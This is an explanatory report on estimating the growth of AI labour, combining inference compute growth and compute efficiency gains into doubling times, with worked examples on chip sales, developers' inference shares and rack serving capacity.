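# How fast the AI workforce grows: inference compute, efficiency gains and the doubling time

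## What is being estimated, and the formula

AI labour is the amount of cognitive work that AI systems can do in a given time. Forecasters often express it as the number of full-time people it would take to do the same work. That number grows for two reasons: companies install more computing power to run models on, and engineers learn to get the same quality of work out of less computing power. To estimate how fast the AI workforce grows, forecasters estimate these two rates and combine them, usually into a doubling time.

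The question comes from economics, where the supply of labour limits how fast output and research can grow. Human labour grows slowly. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026), a UN News article on the International Labour Organization's projections, gives job growth for 2026 of 0.5 per cent in upper middle-income countries and 3.1 per cent in low-income ones. At those rates, employment would take about 139 years and 23 years to double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the growth of the world's human research effort at about 4 per cent a year, which would double it about every 18 years. A single employer can grow faster for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3x a year. But a company hiring at that pace takes most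 of its people from other employers, so the total workforce barely grows.

Anyone who has a trained model and a suitable chip can run another copy of the model. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, traces the argument for explosive economic growth to the fact that the industry can double its stock of AI chips in a year, while nobody can double the human population that fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that if AI systems did all of AI research and development, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the automated research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The population of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

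### The basic terms

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Training creates the model. Inference compute is the computing power a company uses, or has available, for inference. It is always less than the company's total because training and experiments also need chips.

Language models process text in tokens. OpenAI's help page gives the usual rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Output tokens can include internal reasoning that the user never sees.

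A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A model uses about two FLOP per token for each of its active parameters, the internal numbers used to produce that token. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts often convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

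A fixed capability level is a set performance, such as a given score on a given test, whose compute requirement an analyst tracks over time. Fixing the level matters because each year's best model may well need more compute to run than its predecessor, even while matching last year's quality takes less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines one model as more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less training or inference compute. Only inference compute matters for a head count, because a model that needs less compute to train but no less to run adds no workers. The compute efficiency gain is the yearly factor by which the computing power needed for a fixed capability level falls. If a task takes half as many FLOP as it did a year ago, the gain is 2x.

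Finally, a worker-equivalent is the amount of running AI that does the work of one full-time person on tasks the AI can do. The restriction to those tasks matters because a million worker-equivalents of a model that can only translate documents cannot run a hospital.

### The identity and the doubling time

With the quality of work held constant, the quantity of AI labour is a division:

AI labour = inference compute ÷ compute needed per unit of work at a fixed capability level

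The formula divides inference compute, in FLOP per day, by the compute one worker uses, in FLOP per worker-day, to give a number of workers. It is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in its inputs. Tadepalli writes it as a product, X = νZ, where Z is the physical stock of inference compute, ν is the work that one unit of compute yields, and X is "effective compute" in researcher-equivalents. Chan and colleagues use tokens instead of FLOP, dividing the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the tokens that correspond to one researcher's day of work.

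The denominator is the FLOP per token multiplied by the tokens per unit of work. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of a token at constant quality fell about 35-fold a year. But responses to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell only about 16-fold a year. Treating the token as the unit of work would overstate the gain by more than a factor of two.

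To get from levels to growth, divide next year's equation by this year's. The growth factor of a quantity is the multiple by which it grows in a year, and the two growth factors multiply:

growth factor of AI labour = growth factor of inference compute × compute efficiency gain

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln(labour growth) = ln(compute growth) + ln(efficiency gain)

Economists often quote growth in log points because these can be added. Tadepalli reports that OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year, which is a factor of 2.3 (e to the power 0.85). Percentages cannot be added in this way. Two factors that each grow by 100 per cent give 300 per cent growth when multiplied together, and a 95 per cent fall in cost is a 20x improvement, twice the 10x improvement from a 90 per cent fall.

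The doubling time is the time t, in years, at which the growth factor raised to the power t equals 2. In months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor)

The combined doubling time T satisfies 1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂, where T₁ is the doubling time of compute and T₂ is that of efficiency.

In an invented example, a company has 10²² FLOP a day for inference. Its model uses 2 million tokens, at 500 billion FLOP each, to do one worker-day of a certain job to a certain standard. That is 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the company can run 10²² ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10,000 worker-equivalents. A year later, it has 2 × 10²² FLOP a day and a new model that does the same job to the same standard with the same number of tokens, but at 250 billion FLOP each. A worker-day now takes 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the company can run 40,000 worker-equivalents. Labour has grown 2 × 2 = 4x. The doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.386 = 6 months, although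 compute and efficiency each took 12 months to double. If both rates held, the count would reach 160,000 two years after the start and a million after about 40 months.

| Growth factor per year | Natural logarithm | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 0.039 | 212 months |
| 1.5x | 0.405 | 20.5 months |
| 2x | 0.693 | 12 months |
| 2.5x | 0.916 | 9.1 months |
| 4x | 1.386 | 6 months |
| 10x | 2.303 | 3.6 months |
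| 40x | 3.689 | 2.3 months |

At the fast end of the table, large differences in the growth factor correspond to small differences in doubling time. The doubling times for 10x and 40x growth per year differ by little more than a month, yet after three years 10x growth gives a thousandfold increase and 40x gives a 64,000-fold one. It therefore helps to check both columns before concluding that two forecasts agree.

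The two factors are not fully independent. Epoch AI points out in *Train Once, Deploy Many* that a developer with twice the compute can run twice as many copies and also train with twice the compute. The extra training compute tends to produce models that get more output from each unit of inference compute. Some of the historical efficiency gain is therefore a by-product of growth in chips, and might slow if chip growth slowed.

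### Four distinctions

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers in 2025 is a level, so it can't give a doubling time on its own. An error that scales every year's estimate by the same factor changes the level but not the growth rate. If a worker-day in the example really takes ten times as many tokens, the head counts drop to 1,000 and 4,000, but the growth factor is still 4x. The workforce then reaches any given size about 20 months later than estimated. An error that changes over time does distort the growth rate. If the share of chips running models fell from a half to a third during the year, an analyst who assumed a constant share would overstate the growth of inference compute by a factor of 1.5.

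Capacity can also differ from the work actually done. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily output both ways. It got 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day from the hardware, allowing for chips running well below their theoretical speed. It got about 20 trillion from the traffic, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at some 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software that calls the models directly. The two estimates agree, but the hardware range is so wide that this is only weak confirmation. The identity gives capacity if its numerator is the compute available, and work done if its numerator is the compute in use. Neither figure measures the value of the work, and Korinek and McKelvey warn that people use over-powered models for simple tasks and run AI on tasks with little benefit.

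Serving capacity is the number of tokens a stock of chips can process, or agents it can run, at once for a given model and workload. It depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in one year, while computing power grew 2.6x.

Mixing up the fall in price with the fall in the compute needed causes the most trouble in practice. The price fall is the factor by which the money needed for a fixed capability level drops each year, and it reflects chip prices and profit margins as well as better software. An analyst can work in money throughout, dividing spending by the price of a unit of work, or in FLOP throughout. Korinek and McKelvey work in money. They find that US spending on AI compute grew about 2.4x a year in 2024 and 2025, multiply by the 16-fold price fall, and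 get about 39x a year for inference output, assuming providers' margins stayed roughly stable. Physical computing power grew faster than spending, about 3.1x a year, because each dollar bought more of it. Multiplying that 3.1x by the same 16 would give about 50x, which is too high because it counts cheaper computing twice, once in the growth of computing power and again in the price fall.

The identity counts copies of a model whose ability never changes, but developers use much of their progress to build more capable models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) separate quantity from capability by writing effective AI labour as C^γ × K. K is the quantity of AI researchers, which inference compute sets, C is their capability, and the exponent γ determines how much a gain in capability is worth in extra copies. If γ were 2, doubling C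 would be worth as much as quadrupling the number of copies.

Such a rate of exchange may not exist. Tadepalli objects that, on a single scale of research labour, some number of first-year computer science students must equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and finds this implausible. Tadepalli's own model treats capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as "population growth for AI labor" on those tasks. In this model, a rise in capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks and adds no workers. Tadepalli counts better work on a task the AI could already do as an efficiency gain, but Eth and Davidson, in earlier work on the same question, count it as a capability gain.

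A developer can also use a given compute saving only once. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose "AI population" grows about 25x a year, assume that all the progress in training goes into reducing the compute needed to run each copy, and that all the new inference compute goes into running more copies. Developers could instead use the same resources to run fewer but smarter models, or to give each copy more reasoning time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think developers would often prefer those uses, and that their figure therefore probably understates the growth in research effort. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns the value of the workers, so it doesn't justify adding the gain from smarter models to a head count that already uses the same saving.

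### The order of an estimate

1. Measure the chips: the total computing power, the share of it that runs models, and the growth of both.
2. Measure what the chips can serve, for a realistic model and workload.
3. Measure the price fall for a fixed capability level.
4. Isolate the software gain by taking cheaper chips and changes in profit margins out of the price fall.
5. Combine the growth of inference compute with the compute efficiency gain, check that no improvement appears in both, and convert the product into a doubling time.
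6. Convert computing power into workers, which requires a figure for the compute or tokens in one worker-day.
7. Test the unit, by asking whether a fixed capability level still describes work that anyone wants done.
8. Project the result forward. A constant doubling time assumes that both rates hold. Shortages of chips or electricity could lengthen it, and a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and so yield better or more numerous AI systems that improve it further, could shorten it.

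## Measuring growth in total computing power and the share used to run models

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so analysts infer the numbers from company accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of these estimates for the largest chip designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of the growth rates that forecasters use for the world's AI computing power come from it.

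### From company accounts to H100-equivalents

Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates their number from Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing hardware, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's remarks to investors to estimate how much of that revenue came from each chip model, then divides each amount by the model's average price, which it estimates from press and analyst reports. For the first quarter of 2025, it attributes about $19.3 billion to the B200 at about $37,000 a chip, which gives roughly 521,000 chips.

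In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, outside China through October. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, a good match for a method that doesn't use shipping records. The Blackwell figure is about 15 per cent too low, perhaps because the assumed prices are too high or because some Blackwell revenue was counted as Hopper revenue.

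The other designers disclose less. Google buys its chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom, so Epoch AI combines Broadcom's AI revenue with a model of what each TPU costs to make and the margin Broadcom adds. Amazon has disclosed volumes for one of its chips. Only analysts' estimates are available for Huawei. Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia numbers and the least in Amazon's. In most of its 90 per cent intervals for a given chip and quarter, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

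Epoch AI converts different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the 521,000 B200s come to about 1.3 million. Google's TPU v7 counts as 2.3, and the H20, which Nvidia weakened for sale in China, counts as only 0.15. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications, and real performance can differ from them. The difference is large for some workloads, which is why the capacity to run AI agents could grow so much faster than computing power.

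### How fast sales are growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the H100-equivalents sold in each quarter since 2022 and found that sales grew 3.3x a year (90 per cent interval 2.7x to 4.1x), doubling every seven months. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI published a lower estimate of 2.5x a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. This later estimate excludes 2023, when sales grew roughly 6x as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

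The two results are compatible, because one year of 6x growth followed by two years of 2.5x growth averages 3.3x a year. The January figure spreads the 2023 surge over the whole period. The October figure is the better basis for projections from 2026, since nothing suggests that growth will surge that much again.

The January fit may also be slightly too high because its data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, which makes the series jump when they are added. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because these companies accounted for less than 10 per cent of total production as of early 2024. But the trend line is fitted to quarterly sales, and in the dataset these companies account for about 25 per cent of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024.

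Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. A new generation can quickly increase the computing power shipped. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents, although the number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent.

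Other Epoch AI figures are still in circulation. An older series for Nvidia alone had total computing power growing 2.3x a year since 2019, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) used 3.4x for world compute. A forecast that cites "Epoch's growth rate" could therefore mean anything from 2.3x to 3.4x a year, which puts the doubling time anywhere from about ten months to under seven.

### Sales and the installed stock

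The January result is labeled as growth in total available computing capacity, but the regression uses quarterly sales, which measure only the amount added each quarter. The number of AI workers depends on all the chips in place. Sales and the total stock of chips grow at the same rate only if growth has been steady for some time.

Suppose a country has 200,000 identical chips at the end of year 1, including 100,000 it bought that year. Its purchases grow 6x in year 2 and 2.5x a year after that. No chips wear out.

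| Year | Chips bought | Growth in purchases | Chips in place at year-end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | | 200,000 | |
| 2 | 600,000 | 6x | 800,000 | 4x |
| 3 | 1,500,000 | 2.5x | 2,300,000 | 2.9x |
| 4 | 3,750,000 | 2.5x | 6,050,000 | 2.6x |
| 5 | 9,375,000 | 2.5x | 15,425,000 | 2.5x |

The stock's growth factor for a year is 1 plus the ratio of that year's purchases to the stock at the start of the year. To grow 2.5x, the stock needs purchases equal to 1.5 times its opening size. In year 3, purchases are almost 1.9 times the opening stock, because the surge has raised the level of buying while most of the stock still dates from before or during the surge. The stock then grows faster than purchases until the ratio of purchases to stock settles. In the surge year, the stock grows more slowly than purchases because the extra chips are added to a large stock of older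 ones.

The world's total computing power followed a similar pattern. The entries in the January dataset add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. It estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while annual additions grew 2.7x. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported 2.6x growth in computing power, which suggests that the stock's growth has since come close to the 2.5x trend in sales.

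So an estimate of how fast the AI workforce grew in 2025 should use about 3x for world computing power, and a projection from late 2026 should start closer to 2.5x. Growth in the stock also lags when purchases slow down. If purchases in the example stopped growing after year 5, the stock would still grow about 1.6x in year 6.

### Chips that do no work

A chip counts as sold when its maker books the revenue, but a server company may still have to assemble it into a rack and a data centre has to install it. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if this takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The evidence on the delay is thin. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on CoreWeave, a cloud company that reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end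 of that year that it took place "within weeks".

When sales grow steadily, the delay affects the running stock's growth rate only if the delay changes. If the typical delay had shortened from two quarters to one at the end of 2025, the running stock would have jumped from 12 million to 16 million, a one-off gain of a third with no extra sales. Delays lengthened in early 2025, when overheating racks held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months, so the running stock fell behind sales and later caught up.

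Retired chips matter less for now. Epoch AI does not account for them, but removing every chip in its dataset sold before 2024 would cut the total bought by the end of 2025 by only about 8 per cent. Chips last perhaps three to six years, and retirements would matter more if sales stopped growing, because the number of retiring chips would then be a larger fraction of the number of new ones.

Idle time is harder to dismiss, since there is little data on it. The estimates count the chips a company has available, and Epoch AI doesn't model how much of the time they are busy. This could matter a good deal for an estimate of work done, because a company that raised the busy share of its chips from 40 to 60 per cent would get 1.5 times the output from the same hardware.

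### The share that runs models

The growth factor of inference compute equals the growth factor of total compute times the factor by which inference's share of that total changes. Company accounts and leaks to the press show what share of compute spending goes to inference at a few developers.

| Company and period | Research and training | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
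| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The rows differ in quality. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the documents they published when they listed their shares. Anthropic's inference figure is deduced from a reported profit margin of 40 per cent on revenue of $4.5 billion. OpenAI's 2024 figures come from papers it showed to investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how to spread one of OpenAI's research costs over several years. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's split as roughly even. An earlier projection put OpenAI's research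 and training at about $9 billion. Out of a total of about $16 billion, that would leave 44 per cent for inference. On either estimate, inference's share rose steeply from 2024.

Most of the research and training money goes to experiments. The final runs that produce released models account for a small part of it at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments tend to use less of a chip's capacity than final runs do, so the split of spending is only a rough guide to the split of arithmetic operations.

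The split between training and running models also changes within a single day. Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak demand, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so some chips serve customers in the afternoon and train models at night. An annual average of the share used to run models will understate what such a company can serve at its busiest hour.

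The inference share also depends on which chips are counted as a company's own. OpenAI's figures probably leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI thinks these could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. They are all used for inference, so including them at that upper limit would raise OpenAI's inference share for 2025 from 50 to 60 per cent. Anthropic pays for the equivalent chips at its cloud partners, and its figures include them.

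OpenAI's total spending on compute rose 2.4x between 2024 and 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. The share spent on inference rose about 1.9x, so inference spending grew about 4.5x. That share can't keep rising at this rate. Starting from 50 per cent, OpenAI could double its inference compute only once by shifting compute from other uses, and only by giving up research and training altogether. A more plausible rise to 75 per cent over three years would increase inference compute by a factor of 1.5 in all, or about 14 per cent a year. Extrapolating the 4.5x growth would therefore mean assuming that a shift that has mostly already happened will continue at the same pace.

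### Company growth and world growth

The leading developers have recently added computing power faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into H100-equivalents using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. Power capacity roughly tripled each year, but compute roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Estimates for the other developers combine power figures, spending reports and educated guesses.

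| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0x |
| All five | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | 4.2x |

The growth column is less reliable than it looks, because each entry is calculated from two estimates and carries the errors of both. For OpenAI, Epoch AI also ran a second model based on cloud spending. Its estimate for the end of 2025, 1.64 million, is close to the first model's, but its estimate for the end of 2024 is 506,000, which would lower the year's growth to 3.2x. Anthropic's 5.7x compares a 2024 figure derived from its spending with a 2025 figure based on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's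 capacity. Anthropic's reported spending grew only 2.7x between the two years. Some of that difference would disappear if most of the new capacity arrived late in 2025. Epoch AI says cheaper chips and accounting differences may also explain why Anthropic's spending looks low relative to its capacity.

The five developers held about 38 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025 if 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and about half if only 12 million were. Much of the rest has little to do with language models. Meta and Google use many AI chips to choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see, and industry analysts guessed in mid-2025 that 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's chips were used for this. Other chips generate images or run models for biology and robotics. Dividing the world's compute by the compute one language-model worker needs therefore gives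 the number of workers the chips could support if their owners used them for nothing else.

One company's compute can also grow because another's shrinks. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for $15 billion a year. The deal increased Anthropic's compute and reduced SpaceXAI's, leaving the world total unchanged.

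Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending in 2026 is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, which would make compute grow faster than spending. But the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen about 30 per cent by May 2026, which has the opposite effect for companies that rent.

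A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's only while its share of the total can still rise. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading companies that together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. After that, they can grow little faster than the total. Growth of 4x a year fairly describes OpenAI's recent past, but it is too high for a forecast of the world's AI workforce, or of OpenAI's over a decade.

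## Measuring how much AI work the chips can serve

An H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic speed, which a chip running a language model rarely reaches. Its processors are idle much of the time until data arrives from memory, and the size of the memory limits how many users it can serve at once. Nvidia's H200 does the same arithmetic per second as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Both count as one H100-equivalent, yet an H200 can run perhaps three times as many AI agents (models that work through long tasks by calling software tools). An analyst counting AI workers therefore needs to know how much work the chips can serve as well as how fast they calculate.

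### How a model reads and writes

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens together. The chips fetch each parameter from memory once and use it thousands of times, so the speed of prefill is limited by how fast they can do arithmetic. The model also saves intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each word it writes.

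During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips read the parameters and the KV cache again but do only one token's worth of arithmetic with them, so the usual limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory.

Operators get more out of each fetch by serving many users together in a batch, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each of them. But each user has a separate KV cache, so a larger batch requires storing and reading more data, and every user waits longer for each token. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results that MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, published for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks. With five requests at a time, total output was 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, total output was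 about 48,900 tokens a second, but each user got only 32, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. A figure for serving capacity is therefore of little use unless it states the minimum speed that users will accept.

### Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Epoch based the estimate on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips that can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and read 576 terabytes of memory each second. It assumed that each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

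A chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines how long a stage lasts:

time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 GB, which the rack can read in 0.87 milliseconds. Prefill needs one such reading for the whole batch. Decode needs one for each of the 1,000 output tokens, or 868 milliseconds in all. Each user's KV cache is about 280 MB, and reading it 1,000 times adds half a millisecond per user. For the arithmetic, two FLOP per active parameter over 8,000 input tokens come to about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, brings this to about 1 millisecond. With B users in the batch, the times in milliseconds are:

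| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Arithmetic takes longer in prefill, and moving data takes longer in decode. Run one after the other, the two stages would leave first the memory and then the processors underused. Operators avoid much of this waste with chunked prefill, in which the processors read the next batch's input while the current batch is still writing. The arithmetic of both stages then runs alongside the data movement of both stages:

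time for a batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The two terms are equal at 869 users. The formula gives these speeds for one rack:

| Users in the batch | Time for a batch | Output of the rack, tokens per second | Output per user, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
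| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to 869 users, memory is the limit, and an extra user barely slows the others. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and adding users only slows everyone's output. The exact crossover is uncertain because Epoch AI's derivation gives 0.3 milliseconds for the decode arithmetic at one point but uses 0.5 in its sum. With 0.3, the crossover would be about 1,090 users.

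With longer inputs, arithmetic becomes the limit at a smaller number of users, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input length. With 25,000 input tokens, this happens at only 130 users.

Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small "draft" model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Each correct guess saves the main model from reading all its parameters again. Checking takes extra arithmetic, so the method raises throughput only while memory is the limit. Epoch AI estimates that it triples decode speed for a given batch size but raises total throughput by only 1.6x to 2x, because it does not speed up prefill.

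Real systems fall well short of these speeds. Epoch AI calibrated its model on 111 test runs from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic and 30 per cent of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds for each step. Without speculative decoding, that delay alone would limit each user to 200 tokens a second. The calibration cut the estimate for a full rack from just over 600,000 tokens a second to about 400,000. The lower figure is an extrapolation, because the largest test runs used much less than a full rack.

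Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks by the end of 2025, roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6 at no less than 35 tokens a second per user, they could produce:

| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
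| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

With 16 times as much input, the same chips produce one fortieth of the output. An analyst who took the chips' token output from the first row but estimated an agent's token needs from a long coding session would overstate the workforce many times over.

The last row may be too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, so the model reads all 128,000 tokens from scratch. An agent resends almost the same text at every step of a task, so a provider that has kept the KV cache needs to process only the new part.

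Epoch AI projects that capacity for a fixed model will grow 3.4x a year. It bases this on two hardware trends, 3.4x a year for computing power and 4.1x for memory bandwidth, and assumes that whichever grows more slowly will eventually be the limit. Because the 3.4x comes from an assumption about chip supply, it shouldn't count as separate evidence. World computing power grew only 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, which by the same reasoning would give capacity growth of about 2.6x.

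### The Inference Performance Index

Measuring chips by memory bandwidth instead of FLOP/s would still misjudge how much AI work they can serve. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reports that OpenAI's new inference chip reads its memory at 15.4 terabytes a second, nearly twice the GB300's rate. In OpenAI's own tests, the GB300 still produced 20 to 25 per cent more tokens per chip.

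*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines several properties of a chip into one measure, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, based on its arithmetic speed, memory size and bandwidth, links to other chips and support for low-precision numbers. Results are expressed in GB300-equivalents. On this measure, a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. It has 8 times the capacity of an H200, so an H200 has about three times the capacity of an H100.

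The workload explains much of the difference. Each request has a context of 262,000 tokens already in the KV cache, and the model processes about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Prefill hardly matters with so few new tokens, so the chips mostly need enough memory to hold very large caches and enough bandwidth to read them.

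By a rough calculation, Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 GB of memory regardless of the number of users. Its KV cache takes about 35 KB per token, so each context of 262,000 tokens needs about 9.2 GB more.

| System | Total memory | Left for KV caches | Contexts it can hold | Contexts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 640 GB | 140 GB | 15 | 1.9 |
| Server with 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | 628 GB | 68 | 8.5 |
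| Rack with 72 GB300s | 20,700 GB | 20,200 GB | 2,200 | 31 |

The H200 has less than twice the H100's memory but holds more than four times as many contexts, because the model's parameters fill most of the H100 server's memory. The calculation ignores how fast the chips can read the caches, so its ratios differ from Li's, but it reproduces the general pattern.

Capacity also depends on the links between chips. The 72 chips in a rack share one copy of the parameters, which works only if they can exchange results quickly, while the eight chips in a server have to hold a whole copy between them. Li estimates that a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which uses the same silicon, in an eight-chip server. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), from an investment firm, cites a SemiAnalysis test that measured a larger gap. In that test, a B200 chip running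 DeepSeek R1 produced 941 tokens a second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures growth by applying the index to Epoch AI's data on chip sales. The estimate covers all AI chips sold to date and compares the second quarter of 2025 with the second quarter of 2026. Capacity for the long-context agent workload grew 4.6x (90 per cent interval 4.2x to 5.1x), a doubling time of about 5.5 months. Peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x, a doubling time of about 8.7 months.

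Most of the gap comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By mid-2026 it supplied about 73 per cent of the world's agent capacity but only 50 per cent of its peak computing power. Blackwell chips therefore provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity per unit of computing power as other chips. Replacing all the other chips with Blackwell ones of equal computing power would raise total capacity by less than half, so the switch from older chips to Blackwell can't keep capacity growing so much faster than computing power for long.

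The interval of 4.2x to 5.1x allows for uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold. It doesn't cover errors in the index, which leaves out software maturity and each model's peculiarities. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a larger successor to K2.6, a GB300 achieved about half the modelled throughput. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, the growth estimate is unaffected. But software for new chips tends to be less mature, so they may fall short by more. If Blackwell chips reached only half their modelled capacity and all other chips reached theirs in full, growth could have been as low as 2.9x.

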